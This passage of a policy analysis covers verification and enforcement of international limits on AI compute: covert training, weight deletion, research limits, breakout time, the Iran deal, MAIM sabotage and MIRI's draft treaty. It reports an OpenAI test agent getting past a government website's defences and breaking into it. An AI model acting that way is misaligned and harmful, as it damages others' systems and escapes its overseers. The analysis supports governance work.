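A cheat could also rent the chips and split the training into small jobs across several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule. It cites a RAND calculation that training BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Each company would see only small jobs for what looked like unrelated customers. The companies could find the pattern by sharing customer records, but they have commercial reasons not to. Internet providers could look for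 regular bursts of traffic between nodes, although Barnett expects that a competent adversary might disguise them.

The same paper leaves open whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier. If it can, a verifier will have to rely much more on tracking chips from the factory onward.

### Copies of a finished model

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of a few chips can then run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unregistered have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so they could hold such a model. The memory limit that makes secret training harder therefore does little to stop anyone from running a copy.

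If a government admitted that one of its companies had trained a forbidden model and offered to delete it, inspectors could watch engineers erase the files, but this would prove very little. Developers train a model on many chips at once, each holding some or all of the weights, and save snapshots throughout the run. The inspectors would have to show that no weights or snapshots remained and that nobody had copied any before they arrived. Even tamper-proof logs might not be enough. Barnett points out that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to recover weights through a side-channel attack, which extracts secrets from physical traces such as the chip's power use. The developer would have far better access than any outside thief. Barnett calls the verified deletion of a model an unsolved problem.

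This also hurts honest governments, because a state that had deleted the model couldn't prove it. Its rivals would have to plan for the possibility that a copy remained, and some might use this as a reason to build their own.

A copy can also be developed further. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller amount of data) typically needs less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP, this is less than 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in six months. A developer could also train a small model on the outputs of a secret large one. The small model could stay below the threshold and be sold openly while the large one was kept in-house, so outsiders would see only a legal product that was better than expected.

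Barnett thinks that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments should at least monitor what its developer runs and watch for attempts to remove the weights. He concedes that this may come too late. If the weights had spread, the parties would have to monitor any cluster large enough to run the model, and the number of sites to monitor would grow from hundreds or thousands to a large share of the places with AI chips. He thinks that if someone published the weights, stopping people from using them could become effectively impossible.

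Barnett does not regard existing models as dangerous in this way, and the regime he describes would let people keep using them. If he is right, copying becomes a problem only with future models, and an agreement can avoid it by stopping the training run that would produce them. His assumption is easier to defend for superintelligence than for cyberattacks, because current systems have already broken into other people's networks.

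### Research on a few chips

Some draft agreements restrict research as well as compute, so that better methods don't make the compute limits obsolete. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which MIRI's Aaron Scher presented in 2026, examines how others could check whether a country was complying with research restrictions.

Its most discouraging evidence is how small the experiments can be. Barnett found in an earlier study that researchers had developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s at 40% utilization would perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of this size in the world.

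The other half needed more, and developers report that many ideas which work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher also cites work by Gundlach and colleagues finding that the benefit of several of the most important methods depends on the scale of the training run. A secret team could therefore come up with many ideas with little compute but might need a bigger, more visible cluster to learn which ones work.

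Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms:

| Aim | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence work, international search warrants |
| Check known AI organisations | 12 | AI review of their code, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Check declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for unfamiliar methods |
| Keep dangerous tools from spreading | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research |

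Five of the 28 mechanisms, including all three in the last row, prevent or discourage a breach instead of detecting one, so they are not verification in the usual sense. Scher informally ranked the mechanisms within each group by cost and benefit. Nobody has tested the mechanisms against a party determined to cheat.

He considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best way to find covert projects. For known organisations, he prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment records and report only that a project contained a forbidden training method, so no human inspector would see the company's secrets. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had found a way to fool the AI reviewer.

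Even if secret research escaped notice, inspectors could detect its use by reviewing the code of every training run at a monitored data centre and asking about any method they did not recognise. A team that had made a discovery in a hidden laboratory could not then use it on the world's largest clusters without giving itself away. It would have to train on hidden chips as well, and inspectors would again face the problem of finding a hidden cluster.

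Verifiers could also test new models. If compute and research are both frozen, models should stop improving, so an unexplained jump in ability would suggest that somebody had broken a rule. Testing can't reveal a model that no outsider has seen. It is also hard to predict what a given amount of training will produce, so a surprising score would justify an investigation but would not prove a breach.

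Undeclared data centres are the most difficult challenge, according to the study. Search warrants could help if they applied anywhere at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such inspections, which the inspected state may not refuse, but no member has ever done so. A similar power in an AI agreement might deter some cheats, but this record suggests governments would be reluctant to use it.

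### Would research limits slow progress enough?

A ban could be useful even if some research continued. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. He calls the figure speculative.

The ban could have a large effect on compute limits. At the central estimate of a sixfold fall per year, a cluster shrinks from 100,000 chips to 10,000 in 1.3 years. If the ban cuts effort to 10% and progress is proportional to effort, the same reduction takes about 13 years. But researchers probably pursue their best ideas first, so cutting 90% of the effort may remove much less than 90% of the progress. If progress instead follows the square root of effort, the reduction takes about four years, which is still three times as long as without the ban.

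Scher's estimate covers total effort, but treaty designers also have to consider who does the remaining work. A few hundred hobbyists who publish their results are easy to monitor, and everyone learns the same things from them. A government laboratory with the same number of researchers could keep its discoveries secret and build up an advantage for years.

AI systems that can do research themselves would undermine the estimate further, because a secret project would then need only chips, not experts who might talk. Sixteen H100s could run about 160 copies of a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, with each copy writing 50 tokens a second. Such a model needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the chips would produce about 8,000 tokens a second even at only 10% of their rated speed. Running these copies would leave few chips for experiments, however, and researchers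 disagree about how much a shortage of compute would hold automated research back.

An outsider relying on interviews, job records and defectors would notice almost nothing about a project like this. The verifier could watch how people used AI at declared data centres, and Scher thinks companies could easily add AI research to the uses their filters already block. Proving to a foreign inspector that the filter covers every chip would be much harder. He also suggests letting chips run only approved models. Nobody can yet show reliably that a model cannot do research, so the approved list might have to be short.

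A designer should therefore seek early agreement on limiting AI that can do AI research. Whistleblowers and compute limits support each other until such AI exists. After that, the agreement has to rely mostly on compute limits, which automated research may be making less effective.

### An intrusion that nobody noticed

Verification also depends on developers knowing what their own systems have done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without some of the safeguards in its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the site's defences blocked the agent's requests and that it found a way around them. Jose and Thomas (2026) wrote in *Albanese calls OpenAI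 agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The timeline below comes mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the site and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
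| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the site has a weakness | 88 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Other accounts differ by a day because of time zones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which is correct in universal time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) says OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, while Information Age says 12 August, which may be due to the time difference across the Pacific.

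For almost eight weeks, neither the company nor the government knew about the intrusion. OpenAI found it only because the company went back through billions of training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Services Australia's own defences missed the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. OpenAI then took another 29 days to send the email. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

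A legal duty to report could have shortened the 29 days but not the first 54, because OpenAI had not yet found the incident. Only better monitoring of its own tests would have helped then. In November, Albanese accepted a review's recommendation that AI companies be required to report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would add monitoring during training and was reviewing tests back to November 2025, so it may find older incidents.

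The case is weak evidence about secret training runs. A few web requests among billions of test runs are much easier to overlook than ten thousand chips working for a month, and OpenAI was not trying to deceive an inspector. The case bears more directly on rules about what a model may do once it exists. If an agreement required each party to declare any cyberattack by its AI systems, an honest party could break the rule for weeks without knowing. OpenAI could reconstruct the event later because it had kept records, but a company that deleted its logs after a month would have had nothing to search in August.

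### Which losses could governments reverse?

Some of these failures would be temporary. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how reversible each would be.

| Could governments reverse it? | Loss |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; much more efficient kinds of AI, or models that gain dangerous abilities from longer running; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can survive and spread without human help |
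| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; distributed training; failure of research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another model that could, or do either after modification. AI that can automate AI research may therefore count, even if it seems harmless in ordinary use.

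The ranking is the judgement of a researcher at an institute that wants AI development halted, and he gives no measurements to support it. But most of it follows from how easily things can be copied. Nobody can withdraw a training method once it has been published, whereas a government that refuses inspectors can admit them later. The entry for distributed training is the most open to dispute, because companies and small groups have already published many of the methods, which puts them with algorithmic progress in the top row. The "difficult" rating makes more sense if it refers to the chips, which governments could still collect and move to monitored sites.

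One loss can also cause another. In Barnett's analysis, a failure of research limits can lead directly to better distributed training, faster algorithmic progress and new kinds of AI. Each of these lets a cheat use fewer chips, so inspectors have to look inside smaller and more ordinary buildings, and governments have more reason to refuse inspectors entry. A loss in the top row can therefore lead to one in the bottom row, which would be harder to reverse.

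Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so Barnett advises governments to act before they have clear evidence that they are running out of time. One of his cheaper proposals is to sell fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and offer them remote access instead. Keeping the chips in a few large data centres would make hidden clusters and distributed runs harder to set up. It would also give a few cloud companies and their host countries control over more of the world's computing, which governments without their own data centres may not accept.

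## Acting on a suspected violation in time

Detecting a breach helps only if the other parties can still stop it or protect themselves. Breakout time, the interval between the start of a breach and possession of the forbidden capability, sets their deadline. They need part of it to investigate, agree on a response and carry it out. If a verifier has a chance q of detecting the breach in any given month, the chance of detecting it early enough is

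1 − (1 − q)^(breakout time − response time)

with both times in months. If the response takes longer than the breakout, the chance is zero.

Suppose the verifier has a 10% chance of detecting a breach each month (q = 10%) and breakout takes six months. The chance of detecting the breach before breakout is complete is 47% (1 − 0.9^6). If the response takes three months, the verifier must detect the breach within the first three months, and the chance of that is only 27% (1 − 0.9^3). In about 20% of cases, the verifier detects the breach before breakout is complete but too late for anyone to stop it.

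| Change to the example | Chance of finding the breach early enough |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Response in one month instead of three | 41% |
| Monthly detection chance of 20% instead of 10% | 49% |
| Breakout time of 12 months instead of six | 61% |
| All three changes | 91% |

Baker and colleagues note that parties can usually make a check several times faster by paying several times as much for it. They add that this soon stops being worthwhile, because saving a few hours helps little if governments then deliberate for days.

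AI could make the deadline very short. Governments that need three months to respond could not stop the 29-day run described earlier unless they noticed the preparations. If assembling the chips and the site took a year, they would have to discover the project in the first ten of its 13 months. With a 5% chance per month of outsiders noticing, the chance of a timely discovery would be 40%. The agreement would also have to limit cluster size, so that assembling the chips was already a breach.

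### An agreement designed around breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers followed this logic. US negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, instead of two or three months. The deal therefore limited Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the amount of enriched uranium it could keep.

If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work somewhere, it could request access, though Iranian leaders said that military bases were off limits. Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, a commission had seven days to decide, by at least five of its eight votes, and Iran then had three days to comply.

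A party that believed Iran was seriously breaking the deal could start a dispute process of about 35 days and then notify the UN Security Council. The earlier UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran from the return of sanctions, known as snapback.

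Access, dispute and snapback together took up to 89 days, about a quarter of the intended breakout time. With the illustrative 10% monthly chance of detection, the chance of acting in time is 61%. The real chance was probably much higher at declared sites, which the IAEA monitored closely. But sanctions can stop centrifuges only by putting pressure on a government, which may take many more months to give in.

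Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, see snapback as an advance on older treaties, under which the main way to punish a violation was to break the limits in return or withdraw. Either response ends the agreement, and negotiating a new one is slow. Under the Iran deal, the parties could punish a violation without leaving, and Iran could regain sanctions relief by reversing the violation.

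However, snapback could be used only against Iran. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran had no comparable penalty to apply and later exceeded those limits. The deal thus broke down because a party withdrew, not because inspectors found a breach too late.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran restricted inspections. UN sanctions returned through snapback that September, according to Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026). American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026. A memorandum of 14 June opened 60 days of talks, but Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) described a deeply divided Security Council as an obstacle to economic relief for Iran. The IAEA's head said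 that an Iranian pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" checks, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). In September the agency referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, while the UN sanctions committee was paralysed, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

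In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections were impossible in the current security situation, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*. The agency had not inspected the three sites bombed in June 2025 since the attacks. It estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from bomb grade. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* adds that the agency did not know exactly where one enrichment plant was, or whether it held nuclear material.

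Iran's reasons for keeping inspectors out recall the conflict between transparency and security. In The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN inspectors not allowed to visit damaged nuclear sites*, a deputy foreign minister suggests that the IAEA wanted to see how well American weapons had worked. Iran, China and Russia also complain that IAEA warnings preceded each round of attacks and that the attackers used them as a justification, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran, China, Russia Set Conditions for Resuming IAEA Inspections*. The order of events doesn't show that the warnings caused the attacks, but a government that believes they did has a reason to refuse inspections.

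### From a warning to a finding

Most warnings will be false, as the search for hidden data centres showed, so the parties need responses that suit weak evidence as well as strong evidence. A response is worth making if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the suspicion is correct, L is the loss from a missed breach, and C is the cost of the response. The table uses invented costs and a loss of 100. It assumes that each response, with whatever follows from it, would prevent the whole loss.

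| Response | Cost | Worth making if the chance of a real breach exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Inspect the suspected site | 1 | 1% |
| Have the operator switch the chips off during an investigation | 5 | 5% |
| Impose sanctions | 20 | 20% |
| Attack the site | 60 | 60% |

In the earlier screening example, one flagged site in 27 contained a hidden cluster, a chance of just under 4%. That justifies asking about the site and inspecting it, but not a shutdown. When a second independent screen also flagged the site, the chance rose to about 42%, which is enough to justify a shutdown and sanctions but not an attack.

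American and Soviet negotiators created a joint commission to clarify suspected violations in the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and later treaties between the two countries did the same. Experts can ask about an odd reading in private, and an innocent operator loses little by explaining that a cooling unit failed. But a question also warns a guilty operator, who can delete files or move chips before answering. A verifier should therefore secure the relevant records before it asks.

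When a party is suspected of a violation, Baker and colleagues propose temporarily checking a larger sample of its chips, computing jobs and staff. If doubts remain, the parties could let tests reveal more than a pass or fail, or let inspectors read some of the code. A wrongly suspected company would risk losing secrets, and the expense of inspection would give honest operators a reason to keep good records.

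The 24 days that the Iran deal allowed for access would be far too long for a data centre. In that time 10,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The operator could also erase the evidence, whereas uranium leaves traces that are hard to clean up.

A precautionary pause may therefore have to come before the inspection. Baker and colleagues would reserve it for extreme cases because of its economic cost. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price they use elsewhere, idling 10,000 H100s for 24 days would cost about $11.5 million, plus the disruption to customers. The $11.5 million is under 4% of the chips' purchase price at $30,000 each. The parties could agree to compensate any operator whom the inspectors clear, which would make a false alarm easier to accept. A pause at declared sites would not stop a breach at a hidden one.

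Somebody then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to find a violation. If the decision must be unanimous, the accused party or an ally can block it. If a small majority is enough, rivals may convict an innocent state for political reasons. A high standard of proof also gives a cheat reason to commit many small, ambiguous violations. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for this problem. If the verifier is 30% sure of each of ten violations and imposes 30% of the full penalty each time, the total equals three full penalties. An honest party with ten unlucky readings would receive the same total, so these penalties should be easy to reverse.

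Withdrawing a promised reward is one of the milder responses to a violation. Governments have sometimes tolerated a violation for years to preserve an agreement. Egel and Vaynman recall that the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty survived, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF treaty while the dispute continued, and the Soviets addressed the violation only in 1989. The United States could be patient because a single radar did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. A secret AI training run might give a country such an advantage within weeks, leaving the parties no time to design a response after finding it. They would need to agree beforehand on what happens in the first few days after discovery.

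### Evidence that governments cannot show

Suppose an American agency learns of a hidden Chinese data centre by tapping an engineer's phone. If the United States publishes the recording, China will find the tap and cut off the source, but other governments may not believe the accusation without the recording. Coe and Vaynman cite Carnegie and Carson's work on this "disclosure dilemma", in which revealing evidence of cheating can weaken a state's ability to detect the next breach or other states' incentives to comply.

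If the phone provided half of the 10% monthly chance of detection, losing it would cut the chance of finding the next six-month breach early enough from 27% to 14%. A government might reasonably keep quiet about a small violation to protect a source that could reveal a larger one. But the cheating then continues, and the government's partners go on trusting an agreement that one party is breaking.

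Publicizing a violation might convince other states that everyone cheats, but Egel and Vaynman find little sign of this in two cases. Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead to widespread violations by others, and North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not start a rush for nuclear weapons. Unlike these breaches, one by a leading AI power might threaten to leave the rest of the world permanently behind, which would give its rivals a much stronger reason to abandon their own limits.

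The best way around the dilemma is to use secret information to decide where to inspect. Inspectors can then produce their own evidence, which governments can share with allies and adversaries without revealing how they knew where to look. This works only if the accused state admits the inspectors, and that state may be able to infer from the choice of site where it has a leak.

### When doubt leads to war

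Uncertainty about hidden arming can cause a war even when nobody is arming. Debs and Monteiro (2014) modelled a state that can invest in weapons and a rival that can attack first. If the rival could always see the investment, the threat of attack would deter the state from arming and there would be peace. If the investment might go unseen, the state is tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons once they are finished. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not arming. They used the 2003 Iraq war as their example.

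The losses used above show how this could apply to AI. If a government would lose 60 by attacking and 100 if its rival succeeded, an attack makes sense only when the chance of a breach exceeds 60%. If it fears that its rival's success would mean a loss of 400, the threshold falls to 15%. A government that is 20% sure of a breach would then go to war, and four times out of five there would have been no breach.

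An inspection can prevent this. If inspectors would find a real project 80% of the time, then finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists from 20% to about 5%, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman therefore object that theories of hidden arming treat secrecy as fixed, even though a state could choose to open its sites. In Iraq, Saddam was reluctant to do so because he feared the inspections themselves.

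### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would regard this as a threat to its survival and disable the project before it was finished. The expectation of such an attack should deter states from trying to dominate others through AI.

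The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to act before a rival has the weapon. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes the proposed steps, which escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, then wider hostilities. The main red line, the act that would trigger a response, is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without people.

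In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states will want to sabotage such projects whether or not anyone endorses sabotage. They propose making it less dangerous through talks about red lines, agreed escalation steps, and verification. The threat of sabotage could begin without a treaty and later help enforce one.

### What a rival would see, and how soon

Acting in time depends on whether a state can tell that its rival is near the red line. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that it can. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data. He points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. MIRI adds that the automation of AI research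 will advance gradually. If AI does slightly more of the research each month, there may be no particular day when a rival can say the line has been crossed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line need not be exact. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because everyone would notice a grid failure, even if they disagreed about how to respond, while a rival might never notice that a laboratory had stopped using human researchers.

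Estimates of the warning time vary widely. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have automated research producing superintelligence in months to years, but they report that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days to weeks. A state acting alone could respond faster than an inspectorate because it needs no hearing or vote, but skipping those steps removes protection for an innocent rival. If the state needed two weeks to respond and had a 10% chance of detecting a project each month, it would have a 44% chance of acting in time against a six-month project and about a 2% chance against a three-week one.

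The two sides may also read the same evidence differently. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and Washington mistakes this for a final push towards superintelligence and activates its sabotage plans. If each government also fears that the other is about to act, it has a reason to strike first. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers could recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

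Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem. They expect MAIM to reduce it by giving states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat meant to win access depends on a red line that outsiders can already monitor. A state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but that would be much more dangerous coercion. Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that espionage provides a start, since most laboratories have weak security. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to stay weak enough for rivals to watch and sabotage projects, yet strong enough to keep the models from terrorists and other non-state groups. No one has shown that a laboratory could maintain this balance.

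### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project, not end it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier snapshot if somebody corrupts the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams slowed each other's projects but never stopped them. There were only a few of these exercises, so they are weak evidence about real governments.

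A threat only to destroy the project may not deter a state much, either. Hendrycks and Khoja quote researchers at RAND who note that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow it, and that obvious protection would warn everyone else. They also tie the threat to the riskiest methods, so a state could avoid sabotage by choosing safer ones. This suggests the threat is more likely to change how states develop AI than to make them stop.

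In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that AI deterrence lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja, who count reliable retaliation and knowing who attacked among these features, reply that a state can disable an AI project without either. This is true of the sabotage itself, but a sabotaged state that cannot identify the attacker may blame and attack the wrong country.

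In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to block Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison has since become less encouraging. The attacks damaged known sites, but more than a year later inspectors still could not check Iran's most dangerous uranium. A country whose data centres had been bombed might likewise expel inspectors and move its remaining chips to unmonitored sites.

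MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe both, and the response could come before anyone is close to superintelligence. But the world would give up or postpone many of AI's benefits. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any deterrence regime will be temporary because better hardware and algorithms will keep making projects easier, though it grants that the delay could give researchers time to work on safety. Hendrycks and Khoja also want MAIM to last only until states can verify an agreement.

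Other proposals try to make a rival's success less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the United States more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint. In the example above, if better defences cut the feared loss from 400 to 100, a government would need to be 60% sure of a breach before attacking, instead of 15%. It would then have time to ask questions and send inspectors first. Such defences may be hard to build against a technology nobody has yet seen.

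## Applying the steps to three current arrangements

A designer can ask the same six questions about any arrangement on dangerous AI: what it limits, what a breach would look like from outside, what access the parties give, what each party gains, what development could go undetected, and what happens after a breach.

How good the answers need to be depends on each arrangement's aim. MIRI's draft treaty would halt work on superintelligence everywhere, so its verification has to be good enough to catch a determined cheat. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 only has to carry honest warnings in time. Under the White House Accord, which six AI companies signed the same month, companies are asked to control their own work.

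### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, would stop anyone from building superintelligence until developers could do so safely, which might take decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents to keep them at declared sites.

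Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission. The developer must let the treaty's technical body examine all its code and training data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Either inspector could therefore stop a Brazilian company from training a translation model with 10^23 FLOP. The technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above the 10^24 FLOP limit.

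Each country must give the technical body a register of the chips in its larger clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips count as working until inspectors have overseen their destruction, so a company could no longer explain 20,000 missing chips by saying it had scrapped them. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

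The main text gives countries 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit. This looks optimistic, because a timetable in the appendix allows up to two years for the smallest ones. The table shows how many forbidden runs a cheat could finish before each deadline in that timetable. It uses MIRI's training speeds, which are faster than the ones used earlier.

| Cluster just under | Deadline for monitoring it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Runs possible before the deadline |
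|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 10 | 1.2 days | 8 |
| 1,000 H100s | Day 100 | 12 days | 8 |
| 100 H100s | Year 2 | 117 days | 6 |

The runs are a fairly small danger. Even if an owner used all this computation on a single model, the total would be less than 10^25 FLOP. The owner could do more harm by using the time to hide the chips, a risk that MIRI acknowledges. MIRI also estimates that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and tracing those could take longer than registering chips whose owners cooperate.

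The research restrictions cover methods that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods suited to scattered clusters, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The United States and China could also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

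A single discovery could make the compute limit much less effective. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would produce what had previously taken 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI accepts that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI without anyone noticing.

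### Who could refuse an inspection

Any party to the draft treaty could ask for an inspection of a suspected site. If the treaty's Executive Council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search anyone who left. Ten thousand H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a day, and their operator could delete records of what they had computed. But nobody could easily remove thousands of chips from a building under watch, so the procedure is better for finding hidden chips than for finding out what they computed.

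Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. In the earlier example, one screen of 1,000 sites flagged 52, which would take inspectors more than two and a half years to visit. A second, independent screen cut the list to about four. The limit is therefore workable if the parties combine several kinds of evidence before they ask for a visit.

The bigger problem is that the Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Under the draft, either could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The inspected country would also have to approve the individual inspectors. Most countries could not refuse an inspection, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the two countries most able to build superintelligence would have a veto.

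MIRI expects both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, and the draft forbids interference with satellites and similar monitoring. These methods may not settle a suspicion. In the earlier example, a government that was 20% sure of a breach had reason to attack unless an inspection lowered its suspicion. If the suspected country vetoed the inspection, the suspicion would stay at 20% or rise. The veto protects each government's secrets, but it also blocks the safest way to settle a false alarm.

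Treating refusal as a breach, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would strengthen the draft but make it harder to sign. A government may also refuse for reasons other than hiding a violation, as Iraq did. As a compromise, the draft could let the Council choose between a full visit and a narrower one to check only whether a building contains AI chips.

### Penalties and withdrawal

A party accused of a breach would have to respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But 10,000 H100s can reach the training limit in three days, and MIRI's drafters concede that the deadline may need to be shorter. The Council could then order extra monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

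As a last resort, any single party could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities. That party would need "credible evidence" of work on superintelligence and would have to explain publicly, as soon as security permitted, what would make it stop. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but if the United States or China were the attacker, it could veto a finding against itself.

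The draft doesn't define credible evidence. Two governments that fear superintelligence to different degrees could disagree about whether the same satellite photograph justified an air strike, as with the earlier thresholds of 60% and 15%. Agreeing on standards of evidence beforehand would reduce this risk, although a country that had just lost a data centre might retaliate even if it had promised not to.

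A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its larger clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. MIRI knows of no earlier treaty that requires this much. A small country might comply, but nobody could force the United States or China to do so without risking a war. MIRI mentions stronger measures that it left out, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. These would make withdrawal less useful to a country that wanted to cheat, but they would also give each country a way to cripple the other's AI industry during an unrelated crisis.

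### Cost, intrusion and political will

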